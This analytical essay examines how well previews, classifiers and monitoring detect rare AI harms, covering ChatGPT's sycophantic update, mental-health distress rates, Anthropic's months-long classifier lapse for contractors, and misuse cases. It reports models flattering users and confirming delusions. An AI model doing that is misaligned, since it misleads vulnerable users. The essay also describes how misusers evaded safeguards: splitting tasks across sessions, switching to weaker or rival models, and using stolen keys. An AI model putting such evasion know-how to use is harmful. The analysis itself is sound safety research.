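Real conversations show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked, adds that ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed favourable when users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them. People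 who leave ratings are not a random sample, but a developer that relies on complaints may be slow to discover cases involving false beliefs.

Small groups were better than the A/B test at revealing the problem. A handful of expert testers noticed it, and OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as the update was public. An average can hide that kind of reaction. If 60 people in 100 mildly enjoy the flattery and 40 can't stand it, the new version still wins the vote. OpenAI would have learned what was wrong from written complaints by those 40, much as it did from complaints about refused prompts with DALL·E 2. OpenAI has since planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, in which interested users give direct feedback before launch. A few hundred such users would probably have been enough to catch a failure this conspicuous.

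A preview with 3,000 users might not have been enough to expose the problem in the version before the April update. OpenAI rolled back to that version, which it had released in late March, though Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had included it when he described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. In March, Altman had also received a run of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The March version had still been public for a month without OpenAI withdrawing it. Having hundreds of millions of users instead of 3,000 does not help expose a problem if nobody is measuring how often it occurs.

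### Harms that affect one user in a thousand

OpenAI was not yet counting users in distress. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

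In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how common such distress was. The table applies these estimates to a preview of 3,000 representative users and to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Expected among 3,000 | Chance of at least one among 3,000 | Expected among 800 million |
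|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 2.1 | 88% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 4.5 | 99% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 4.5 | 99% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows should not be added. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. The estimates come from a sample of conversations that its safety team analysed after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, so they do not show how common these signs were in April or how much the flattery contributed.

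These are harms to users, not misuse. A person in crisis is not trying to hurt anyone else and has no special reason to avoid a preview, so vetting should skew the count less than it does for fraud. The mix of uses can still skew it. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. A preview offered to programmers at work would therefore contain few of the conversations in which this sort of harm arises.

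### Recognising two people among 3,000

A preview of 3,000 people would thus probably include somebody showing signs of psychosis or mania, but the developer would still have to find that person. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 32 people, of whom two would be real cases. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

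Reading messages one at a time would help little. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a seventh of the share of users who do. If affected users write about as many messages as other people, roughly six in seven of their messages show no such signs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that warning signs can build up over a long conversation, or across several, even when no single request seems alarming.

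Clinicians would not always settle the question. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether the model's responses to serious mental health situations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. With only two cases, a disagreement about one could change the conclusion for half of them.

Then the developer would have to work out whether the product had played any part. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts also occur without chatbots, and the 0.07% is the share of users who show possible signs, whatever the cause. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of the cases linked to AI involved a first episode of psychosis. A first episode is especially hard to attribute because there is no earlier one to compare it with. The chatbot may have brought it on or made it worse, or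 the patient may have started talking to the chatbot obsessively because the illness had already begun.

Comparing two versions of the model could answer this for users as a group, but it takes far more people than a typical preview has. If a new version doubled the rate of possible psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14%, a preview of 3,000 users would contain 4.2 cases on average, compared with 2.1 under the old version. But it would have a 21% chance of containing two or fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 34,000 users on each version, even with a perfect monitor. To detect a 20% increase in the rate, it would need about 620,000 on each.

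Problems this rare are roughly at the limit of what a preview of 3,000 people can show. By the rule of three, seeing no cases would put the rate below 0.1%. OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis is below that figure, and its estimate for suicidal planning is above it. Misuse by one person in 100,000 would be 70 times rarer than the possible signs of psychosis, and people who misuse a system often try to hide it.

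### Measuring distress without waiting for emergencies

Small studies can still reveal something about these harms if they measure milder effects that everyone experiences to some degree. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount. A group that size would average less than one case of possible psychosis in a given week. But the researchers measured mental and social outcomes for every participant and found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, since unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but it gave OpenAI a reason to investigate heavy use.

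A developer can also test the model's responses directly. OpenAI scored its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The October version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI picked conversations that models tend to fail on, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. But a preview of 3,000 people would have produced only a few conversations of this kind, too few to show the improvement so clearly.

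### Figures from 2026

OpenAI's main updates in 2026 gave no new estimates of how many users were in distress. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. The May post on context reported a 50% increase in safe responses in test conversations where a risk of suicide or self-harm became clear gradually. An April article from the health news site STAT, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), still used the October rates.

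The most detailed new numbers come from Sharma and colleagues, who used a language model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. They found signs that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief in 0.048%, which they consider a lower bound because people often don't come back to report what happened. These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's shares of users. At these rates, a sample of 3,000 conversations would contain only about two with severe potential for distortion and one or two with signs of a distorted belief.

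The severe rate depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between moderate and severe. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a moderate conversation rated as severe would still fall within that margin. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 245 conversations have moderate potential for reality distortion, making them about five times as common as severe ones. If the model had rated one in ten of the truly moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe total.

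## Fifty thousand vetted contractors without biological filters, 2025–2026

A preview of 3,000 people is too small to reveal much about misuse by one person in 100,000. From May 2025 to April 2026, an accident at Anthropic let about 50,000 contractors, almost 17 times as many people, use its models without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic later searched their conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The accident served as a natural experiment, but it reveals very little about what the public would do.

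### One setting, two failures

The contractors worked on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where people talk to a model or rate its answers to help the company improve it. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes the report at length, explains that the classifiers had not run on any traffic through these platforms since Anthropic first deployed models with such safeguards. The contractors produced about 133 million exchanges in that time. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

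A flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The review queue for these platforms would have been empty whether or not the users were harmless. The classifiers' sensitivity $s$ was therefore zero for eleven months, much as it had been for flattery in the GPT-4o trial.

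Someone could have exposed the fault with a simple test, by sending a prompt that the classifiers should block and checking whether they did. Red-teamers on the platforms were already sending prompts of roughly this kind. Either nobody noticed that the classifiers never blocked anything, or nobody found it odd, perhaps because professional red-teamers expect some attacks to succeed.

### Searching the transcripts afterwards

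Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, to check every message people had sent in the affected period for harmful biological content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of Anthropic's report, the search covered retained transcripts, so it could not have found misuse in any that Anthropic had deleted.

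Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either ordinary research or a weapon.

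The 30 random transcripts are weaker evidence than the 62. If staff drew them from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, a clean sample of 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 bad transcripts among the 378. Red-teaming was also the obvious place to hide misuse, because requests for dangerous biology would have looked like part of the job to staff reading the transcripts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

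Reading flagged transcripts also can't show how much the scan missed. The Next Web doesn't report the scan's sensitivity, but the red-teaming conversations could be used to estimate it, since they are in effect planted examples. If red-teamers had held 500 conversations seeking harmful biological help and Sonnet 5 had flagged 378, its sensitivity would be about 76%. The scan would probably catch a smaller share of real misuse, because a real misuser has reason to hide a request from Anthropic's reviewers, while a red-teamer would disguise one only to fool the model.

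Someone could also spread a weapons project over many conversations. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because the requests in such a project may look harmless one at a time. If Sonnet 5 reviewed each transcript separately, it could for the same reason have missed a user patient and serious enough to work this way.

### Why 133 million exchanges count as 50,000 people

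Assuming for now that the scan missed nothing and the contractors acted independently, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/50,000, or about 1 in 17,000, on the share of such contractors who would misuse the models in this way. A clean preview of 3,000 people gives a looser limit of 1 in 1,000.

Applied to exchanges, the same rule gives 3/133,000,000, or about 1 in 44 million. This figure overstates the evidence because each contractor produced about 2,660 exchanges on average, and those are not independent trials. With the design effect for $\rho = 0.2$ used in the earlier examples, the 133 million exchanges are equivalent to about 250,000 independent ones, or five per contractor. Even another year of exchanges from the same contractor would add almost nothing. An intention to build a weapon is presumably a much more stable trait than $\rho = 0.2$ implies, which would bring the effective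 sample size closer to 50,000, the number of contractors.

Even 50,000 may overstate the number of independent people, because contractors at the same vendor went through the same hiring process and may have done similar work. If 50 vendors each supplied 1,000 contractors, and the correlation between colleagues were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 11. The sample would then be equivalent to roughly 4,500 independent people, and the upper limit would be about 1 in 1,500. The number of vendors and the correlation are invented, but they show that a correlation too small to notice can make a large sample equivalent to a much smaller independent one.

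The upper limit also depends on how long each contractor stayed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. If that is right, contractors who left after a few days didn't have time to commit the misuse and should not count as trials. If only half stayed long enough, the upper limit doubles to about 1 in 8,300. Short conversations are also poor evidence of brief contact, since the same person can come back every day.

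Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the premise in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Someone trying to make a weapon may be stuck on only one or a few steps, and a single exchange might be enough to get past one. On this view, every contractor counts as a trial, however brief the job, but the shortness of the conversations is much less reassuring. If Anthropic's argument is right, the gap is less likely to have caused harm, but the clean result is also less informative.

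### What "vetted" meant

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to the August report. CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the threat of individuals or small groups with limited resources using AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. These vendors presumably checked little more than whether applicants were fit for the work.

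The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published while the gap was open, listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among the company's protections. But 50,000 people had an exemption that Anthropic had not vetted them for.

Weak screening made the accident more dangerous, but it also made the clean result more informative about the public. If screening had been perfect, the selection ratio $r$ would have been zero and the result would have provided no evidence about the public. Because vendors screened carelessly, the contractors were closer to a cross-section of the people who applied. Nobody can therefore cite their good behaviour as proof both that vetting works and that dangerous people are rare.

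The people who applied were still unlike the public. They wanted paid work, and they presumably knew that a feedback platform exists to collect what its users type, but probably not that the classifiers were off. Even without a background check, someone looking for help with a weapon therefore had good reason to avoid the job and no particular reason to seek it out.

The next table shows how much this matters, using the earlier formula for the upper limit on the public rate, $3/(nrs)$, with $n = 50{,}000$. It ignores the problems of vendors and short stays.

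| Selection ratio $r$ | Sensitivity of the scan $s$ | Upper limit on the public rate | Misusers this allows among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 17,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 8,300 | 12,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 in 830 | 120,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 in 83 | 1.2 million |

If contractors were a hundredth as likely as the public to work on a biological weapon, and the scan caught half of the attempts, their clean record could not rule out that one user in 83 is working on one. Nobody thinks the rate is that high, but even under the first row's assumptions of perfect detection and no selection, the record is consistent with thousands of misusers.

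The effect on a developer's beliefs is similarly small. The developer again starts from even odds between a public misuse rate of zero and one of 1 in 100,000. With $r = 1$ and $s = 1$, the extra people make a real difference, since the clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate to 38%, compared with 49% after a clean preview of 3,000. With $r = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, the contractors' clean result also lowers it only to 49%.

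Misuse was found among other users. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported that the company had stopped bad actors whose activities included research that could have led to biological weapons. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026, which overlaps with the last months of the gap. The difference between these users and the contractors could be due to the size of the contractor group rather than to vetting. If one person in a million attempts such research, a random group of 50,000 has only a 5% chance of including at least one of them.

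### The stolen key

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform, obtained an API key (a credential that lets software send requests to a model), and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was restricting to selected partners. The Next Web reports that this access stayed open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them, with no biological classifiers blocking requests.

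Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or reached customer data. Anthropic also reviewed the logs, and thezvi agrees with the company that biological misuse was unlikely. He would worry far more about distillation (collecting a model's answers to train another model).

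The incident shows that the vendors' vetting had not kept out people willing to exploit a security flaw, much as OpenAI's vetting had not kept rule-breakers out of the early DALL·E 2 preview. If "a few" means three, they were about 1 in 17,000 of the contractors, counting only those who were reported. This figure doesn't measure interest in weapons, because many people who would use a powerful model without permission would never want to hurt anyone.

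The incident is more worrying for what it shows about detection. Anthropic took 90 minutes to react once an outsider told it about the route, but the route had already been open for weeks, and the company's own monitoring apparently had not caught it. If the outsider had not reported it, the contractors' record for April would have looked clean in this respect too.

### Gaps that nobody has found

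Anthropic concluded from the missing classifiers that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The inference is sound and resembles the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate, but it can't yield a number without a count of the places Anthropic checked.

The February report rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". According to the August report, it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and Anthropic now rates the February risk as low. Anthropic raised the rating because it learned that a safeguard had been missing, even though the scan found no misuse. That seems right, because finding no misuse in one neglected channel provides no evidence about whether there are other neglected channels.

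In his commentary, thezvi agrees with Anthropic about what to worry about most. He stresses how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. If someone told him they had beaten the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover. That possibility matters for any estimate of $s$. Suppose the classifiers catch 90% of the misuse that passes through them, and 1% of all traffic bypasses them. If misuse is spread evenly across traffic, the overall sensitivity is still 89%. If misusers look for the gap and half of all misuse goes through it, the overall sensitivity falls to 45%, although the classifiers still cover 99% of traffic.

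ai.rud.is argues that going eleven months without a safety-critical control, with its logging also disabled, is not a minor incident, whatever the outcome. That is the better way to judge it, because Anthropic was lucky that the contractors showed restraint, and their restraint doesn't make the fault any less serious.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the company's review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in governing the company, can demand an external review of these reports but had not done so for the August edition. The evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that paper covered a different section and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. The account of the scan of the contractors' transcripts and the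 reading of the 62 therefore comes from the company that made the mistake.

Anthropic volunteered that account and says it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when the August report came out. Rivals may have looked and found nothing, found something and not disclosed it, or never looked.

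## Severe misuse found after full release

Anthropic found no clear attempt at a biological weapon in its contractors' transcripts, but some biological research by its other users worried it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage and fraud to weapons design. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases instead of typical ones, so the report illustrates severe misuse well but is poor evidence of how common it is.

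The table lists a fraud network, a hacking campaign and all five of the report's biological cases. An unsupported country is one where Anthropic does not offer its models.

| Case | Who | How long | Access | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Virologists on a platform for life scientists, and its developer | Found in May 2026; back within days of a ban | A platform that hid users' locations, plus resellers | A classifier blocked a grant application |
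| Bird flu | A researcher outside the United States | Several weeks | Rented US servers and an anonymous email address | Not stated |
| Orthopoxviruses | A grant applicant at a state-associated laboratory | About an hour, on an account active for days | A reseller's shared account | Not stated; logins matched a banned account farm |
| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Not stated | From an unsupported country | Not stated; the ban was for evading the country block |
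| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Not stated, but the work included quarterly reports | From an unsupported country | Not stated; the ban was for evading the country block |
| Dating apps | A China-based app studio | At least two weeks in April 2026 | Resellers and throwaway accounts | Not stated |
| Political hacking | One French-speaking activist | About a month in spring 2026 | Stolen API keys | Not stated |

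Anthropic names the first warning sign in only one of the seven cases, presumably to avoid teaching others what to hide.

### Five biological cases

Claude never answered the request that began the chikungunya case, which concerned an application to fund gain-of-function research on the virus. Chikungunya is spread by mosquitoes and can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. Gain-of-function research genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, in this case the ability to spread and to evade immunity. Such work can help people design vaccines, and the researchers appeared from the application to be civilians. But they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further even though its classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

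Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life scientists, whose developer had set up a competitor's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days, and Claude then helped edit documents from the chikungunya research. An AI developer that counted only harmful answers would have recorded no incident in May, because the evidence was a refused request.

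The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning experiments, analysing data and writing up results. The viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The plan included making the virus better adapted to mammals. Anthropic thinks the project was at a very early stage, though the laboratory probably had physical samples. Because classifiers block this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used two of its weakest, and the company estimates that the help was mostly clerical. A preview of a new, well-guarded model would have missed this person, because those safeguards gave the researcher a reason to keep using older models.

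The third case was much quicker: in about an hour, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The applicant proposed to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, by finding viral genes that disable an immune defence and confirming that removing one weakens the virus in mice. The classifier allowed the work because weakening a virus is a normal aim of medical research, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus. The speed gives some support to Zvi Mowshowitz's doubt that dangerous help must take weeks, although getting from a grant application to a weapon would take much more work.

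In the last two cases, the researchers worked on substances that do not spread from person to person. One built an atlas of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the targets were paralytic, and the researcher cited articles on the dangers of such design work. The other redesigned several toxins by computer, also for largely medical purposes, and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. This researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. Anthropic's classifier mostly allowed both projects, as intended, because the company built it to keep known weapons from novices, not to judge experts' work on new compounds.

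Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. It describes them as working scientists and withholds their names, institutions and countries. Even knowing their intentions might not show whether their work would contribute to weapons. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

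All five cases involved people who got around Anthropic's country restrictions, but that is weak evidence of a bad purpose, because a cancer researcher in the same country would have to do the same to use Claude. The request for vague descriptions is more suspicious, though state programmes may demand secrecy for many reasons. There may therefore be no confirmed attempts to build a biological weapon among the five cases.

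Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of which it considered ordinary civilian science. McPhillips overstates this finding in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* by describing all 35 as potentially concerning.

### A dating studio and a stolen key

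There is less doubt about the dating apps. The studio advertised more than 20 apps as fully human, but about three in four profiles were characters run by Claude. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, sending about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for video calls and other tasks Claude could not do, which made the apps more convincing.

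The studio used many throwaway organisations as well as its employees' own accounts, so a count of accounts would make a single operation with at least 25,000 potential victims look like many separate misusers. A rate of misuse per user is therefore a poor measure of the harm. The studio had also designed its apps to look different while app stores were reviewing them. A company that does this could presumably also behave well for a few weeks during an AI preview.

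The activist in the hacking case targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which showed people's political opinions. The activist then built a site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

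Legitimate customers owned the API keys, so the activist's requests blended in with theirs. Vetting doesn't necessarily keep misusers out, because a developer may have checked a customer thoroughly and know nothing about the person who stole the customer's key. Some criminals also want early access. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model and failed each time. The selection ratio is probably low for people who would have to apply under their own names, but it could be higher for those prepared to steal someone else's access.

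### Why a single message looks harmless

Anthropic could not see the deception in the dating apps from any one conversation. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, in which users know they are talking to a machine. The apps were fraudulent because of their advertising and payment system, which were outside the chat.

Scammers using ChatGPT left similar traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Cambodia-linked romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Some of its workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Others had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed the amount they hoped to take from each victim. A second group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and most often used ChatGPT to translate messages. Translation is an ordinary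 request, and it was part of a fraud here only because the law firms were fake.

Many weak signs can together be strong evidence of misuse, even when misuse is rare. Suppose that one user in a million runs a scam like this, and that a certain kind of request is twice as common among scammers as among everyone else. Seeing it once raises the odds from about 1 in a million to 2 in a million. Twenty such signs, if they were independent, would multiply the odds by $2^{20}$, or about a million, making it about as likely as not that the user is a scammer. Real signs overlap, so an investigator would need more than twenty, and would have to consider a user's messages together rather than one at a time.

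People can make misuse harder to detect by dividing up the work. A team in Yemen spread the development of missile guidance software over many sessions so that none revealed its full purpose. Claude refused nine in ten of an Iranian spyware developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks. A Russian procurement manager buying goods for Russian government and defence customers asked for price quotes and supplier searches, and Anthropic considered each request mundane.

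Other operations become visible only when investigators connect accounts. About 70 news sites looked independent until Anthropic traced them to a single operator through their shared servers. A Russian team building a drone swarm had nine accounts, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance work. An investigator who checked one at random would probably have cleared the whole team.

Sometimes the decisive information comes from outside the company. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation. Much of what the user had asked for looked like a local journalist's work, but the investigators already knew that Wagner had created and funded the radio station involved.

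The same problem arises in hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied accounts that Anthropic had banned and found that the number of techniques a hacker used was a poor indicator of how dangerous the hacker was.

Guru and colleagues scored hackers by how much AI had helped them and how much harm they could do. One espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each did. It stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out successive steps with little human direction. An investigator can see this only by following the whole operation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled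 only about 20.

OpenAI's investigators also focus on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A preview gives them fewer accounts to connect and less time for a pattern to form.

### Hazardous questions to ChatGPT

OpenAI's threat reports from 2026 are mostly about fraud and propaganda. The February report covers two scams, an attempt to target US officials and others, and four influence operations. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China and whose posts attracted little attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that in August OpenAI banned a pro-Russian group that was promoting a think tank with misattributed research.

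Neither the February report nor the June report includes a biological case, but OpenAI may still have seen some. In July, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Most of the questions were about poisons, according to OpenAI (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that some users received step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not alert the authorities.

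These users' intentions are as uncertain as those of Anthropic's scientists, but for different reasons. The scientists had plausible purposes and specialised knowledge, while someone who asks a chatbot outright for a poison might be a murderer, a crime writer or a bored teenager. Anthropic argues that people who state malicious intent openly are often unsophisticated. If so, monitoring for blatant questions will mainly find the people least able to act on the answers.

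OpenAI's own testers could have found that the model would comply with these requests, although OpenAI needed a large number of users to learn that hundreds of people would make them.

### Estimating how rare these users are

Anthropic's published ban totals seem a natural starting point for estimating a rate. The first figure in the table comes from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the second from the January 2026 edition, and the third from the July 2026 edition.

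| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but severe misuse may not have. The totals include every violation, and most have nothing to do with weapons or targeted fraud. The first edition mentions only breaches of the usage policy, while the later ones also mention the terms of service and the country restrictions, so the totals may not be comparable. The totals also count accounts rather than people. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in just one of the two main pools through which it copied Claude's abilities.

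Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. They are a subset of the cyber bans, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about each account to classify its techniques. Among them, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into, which was the strongest marker of a high-risk user.

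The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The figures also cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and selected, so they do not measure how the public's behaviour changed.

None of the three ban reports gives the number of users needed to turn these counts into rates. The next table is based on an assumed 100 million users for Claude, as in the earlier examples. For ChatGPT, it uses the 800 million weekly users of October 2025 and counts "hundreds" as 500. It treats preview users as a random sample of the public.

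| Published count | Number | Rate per user | Expected among 3,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber accounts in the study | 832 | 1 in 120,000 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| Those moving through hacked networks | 54 | 1 in 1.9 million | 0.0016 | 0.16% |
| Biological cases, counted as one user each | 5 | 1 in 20 million | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| People asking ChatGPT about poisons or bioweapons | about 500 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.0019 | 0.19% |

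If Claude had only 10 million users, the expected numbers in the first three rows would be ten times as high. A preview would then have a 22% chance of including at least one of the 832, but still only a 0.15% chance of including any of the five biological cases. With 100 million users, the developer would have to admit about 45 million to the preview to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those five.

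These counts also built up over many months. If the 832 bans were spread evenly over the year, a six-week preview of 3,000 people would include about 0.003 of them on average, not 0.025.

All of these rates except the biological ones are lower bounds on misuse. Some or all of the biological cases may have been legitimate research. Two kinds of undercounting affect a preview differently. One is that Anthropic detected more cyber misuse than it included in the study. If it had banned 8,320 such accounts instead of 832, a preview with equally good monitoring would record an average of 0.25 accounts, ten times as many.

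Suppose the 832 were all the cases Anthropic caught, but only 1% of the total. A preview of 3,000 would then contain about 2.5 such users on average. If the developer still caught only 1% of them, it would detect an average of 0.025 users, as before. Undetected misuse therefore means there are more dangerous users among the public, but it doesn't make a preview more likely to reveal them unless the developer monitors preview users more closely than it later monitors everyone else.

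A preview with 3,000 users is small enough for reviewers to read everyone's conversations, which would not be feasible with 100 million users. Close reading could multiply the chance of noticing a hacker who is already in the preview. It cannot help much with biological misuse, because the expected number of people attempting it in the preview is close to zero and experts might disagree about what they were reading.

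### What full release still missed

Defenders of previews can reply that full release does not guarantee that the developer will notice misuse either. Anthropic's cases support this reply. The activist used stolen keys for about a month. After the bans, users of the chikungunya platform kept reaching Claude through partners whose service retained no data, so Anthropic had little to review. In one surveillance case, linked to Chinese security agencies, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard interrupted it.

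Detection can also come too late. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local computers with other models, so the ban did not stop it.

The detection formula shows how far scale can compensate for weak monitoring. If one person in a million commits a certain kind of misuse and the monitor catches 1% of it, a representative preview of 3,000 people has a 0.003% chance of recording a case. Among 100 million users the chance is 63%, but about 99 of the expected 100 misusers would go unnoticed. If the monitor cannot detect that kind of misuse at all, the chance is zero in both groups.

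Full release thus gives a developer many more opportunities to find the first case of severe misuse, but it also lets the other cases proceed. How many the developer finds depends on work that can start well before release, such as keeping records, linking accounts and arranging for outsiders to report what they know. The classifier that blocked the chikungunya application is an example, because it gave Anthropic a reason to examine users it might otherwise never have looked at.

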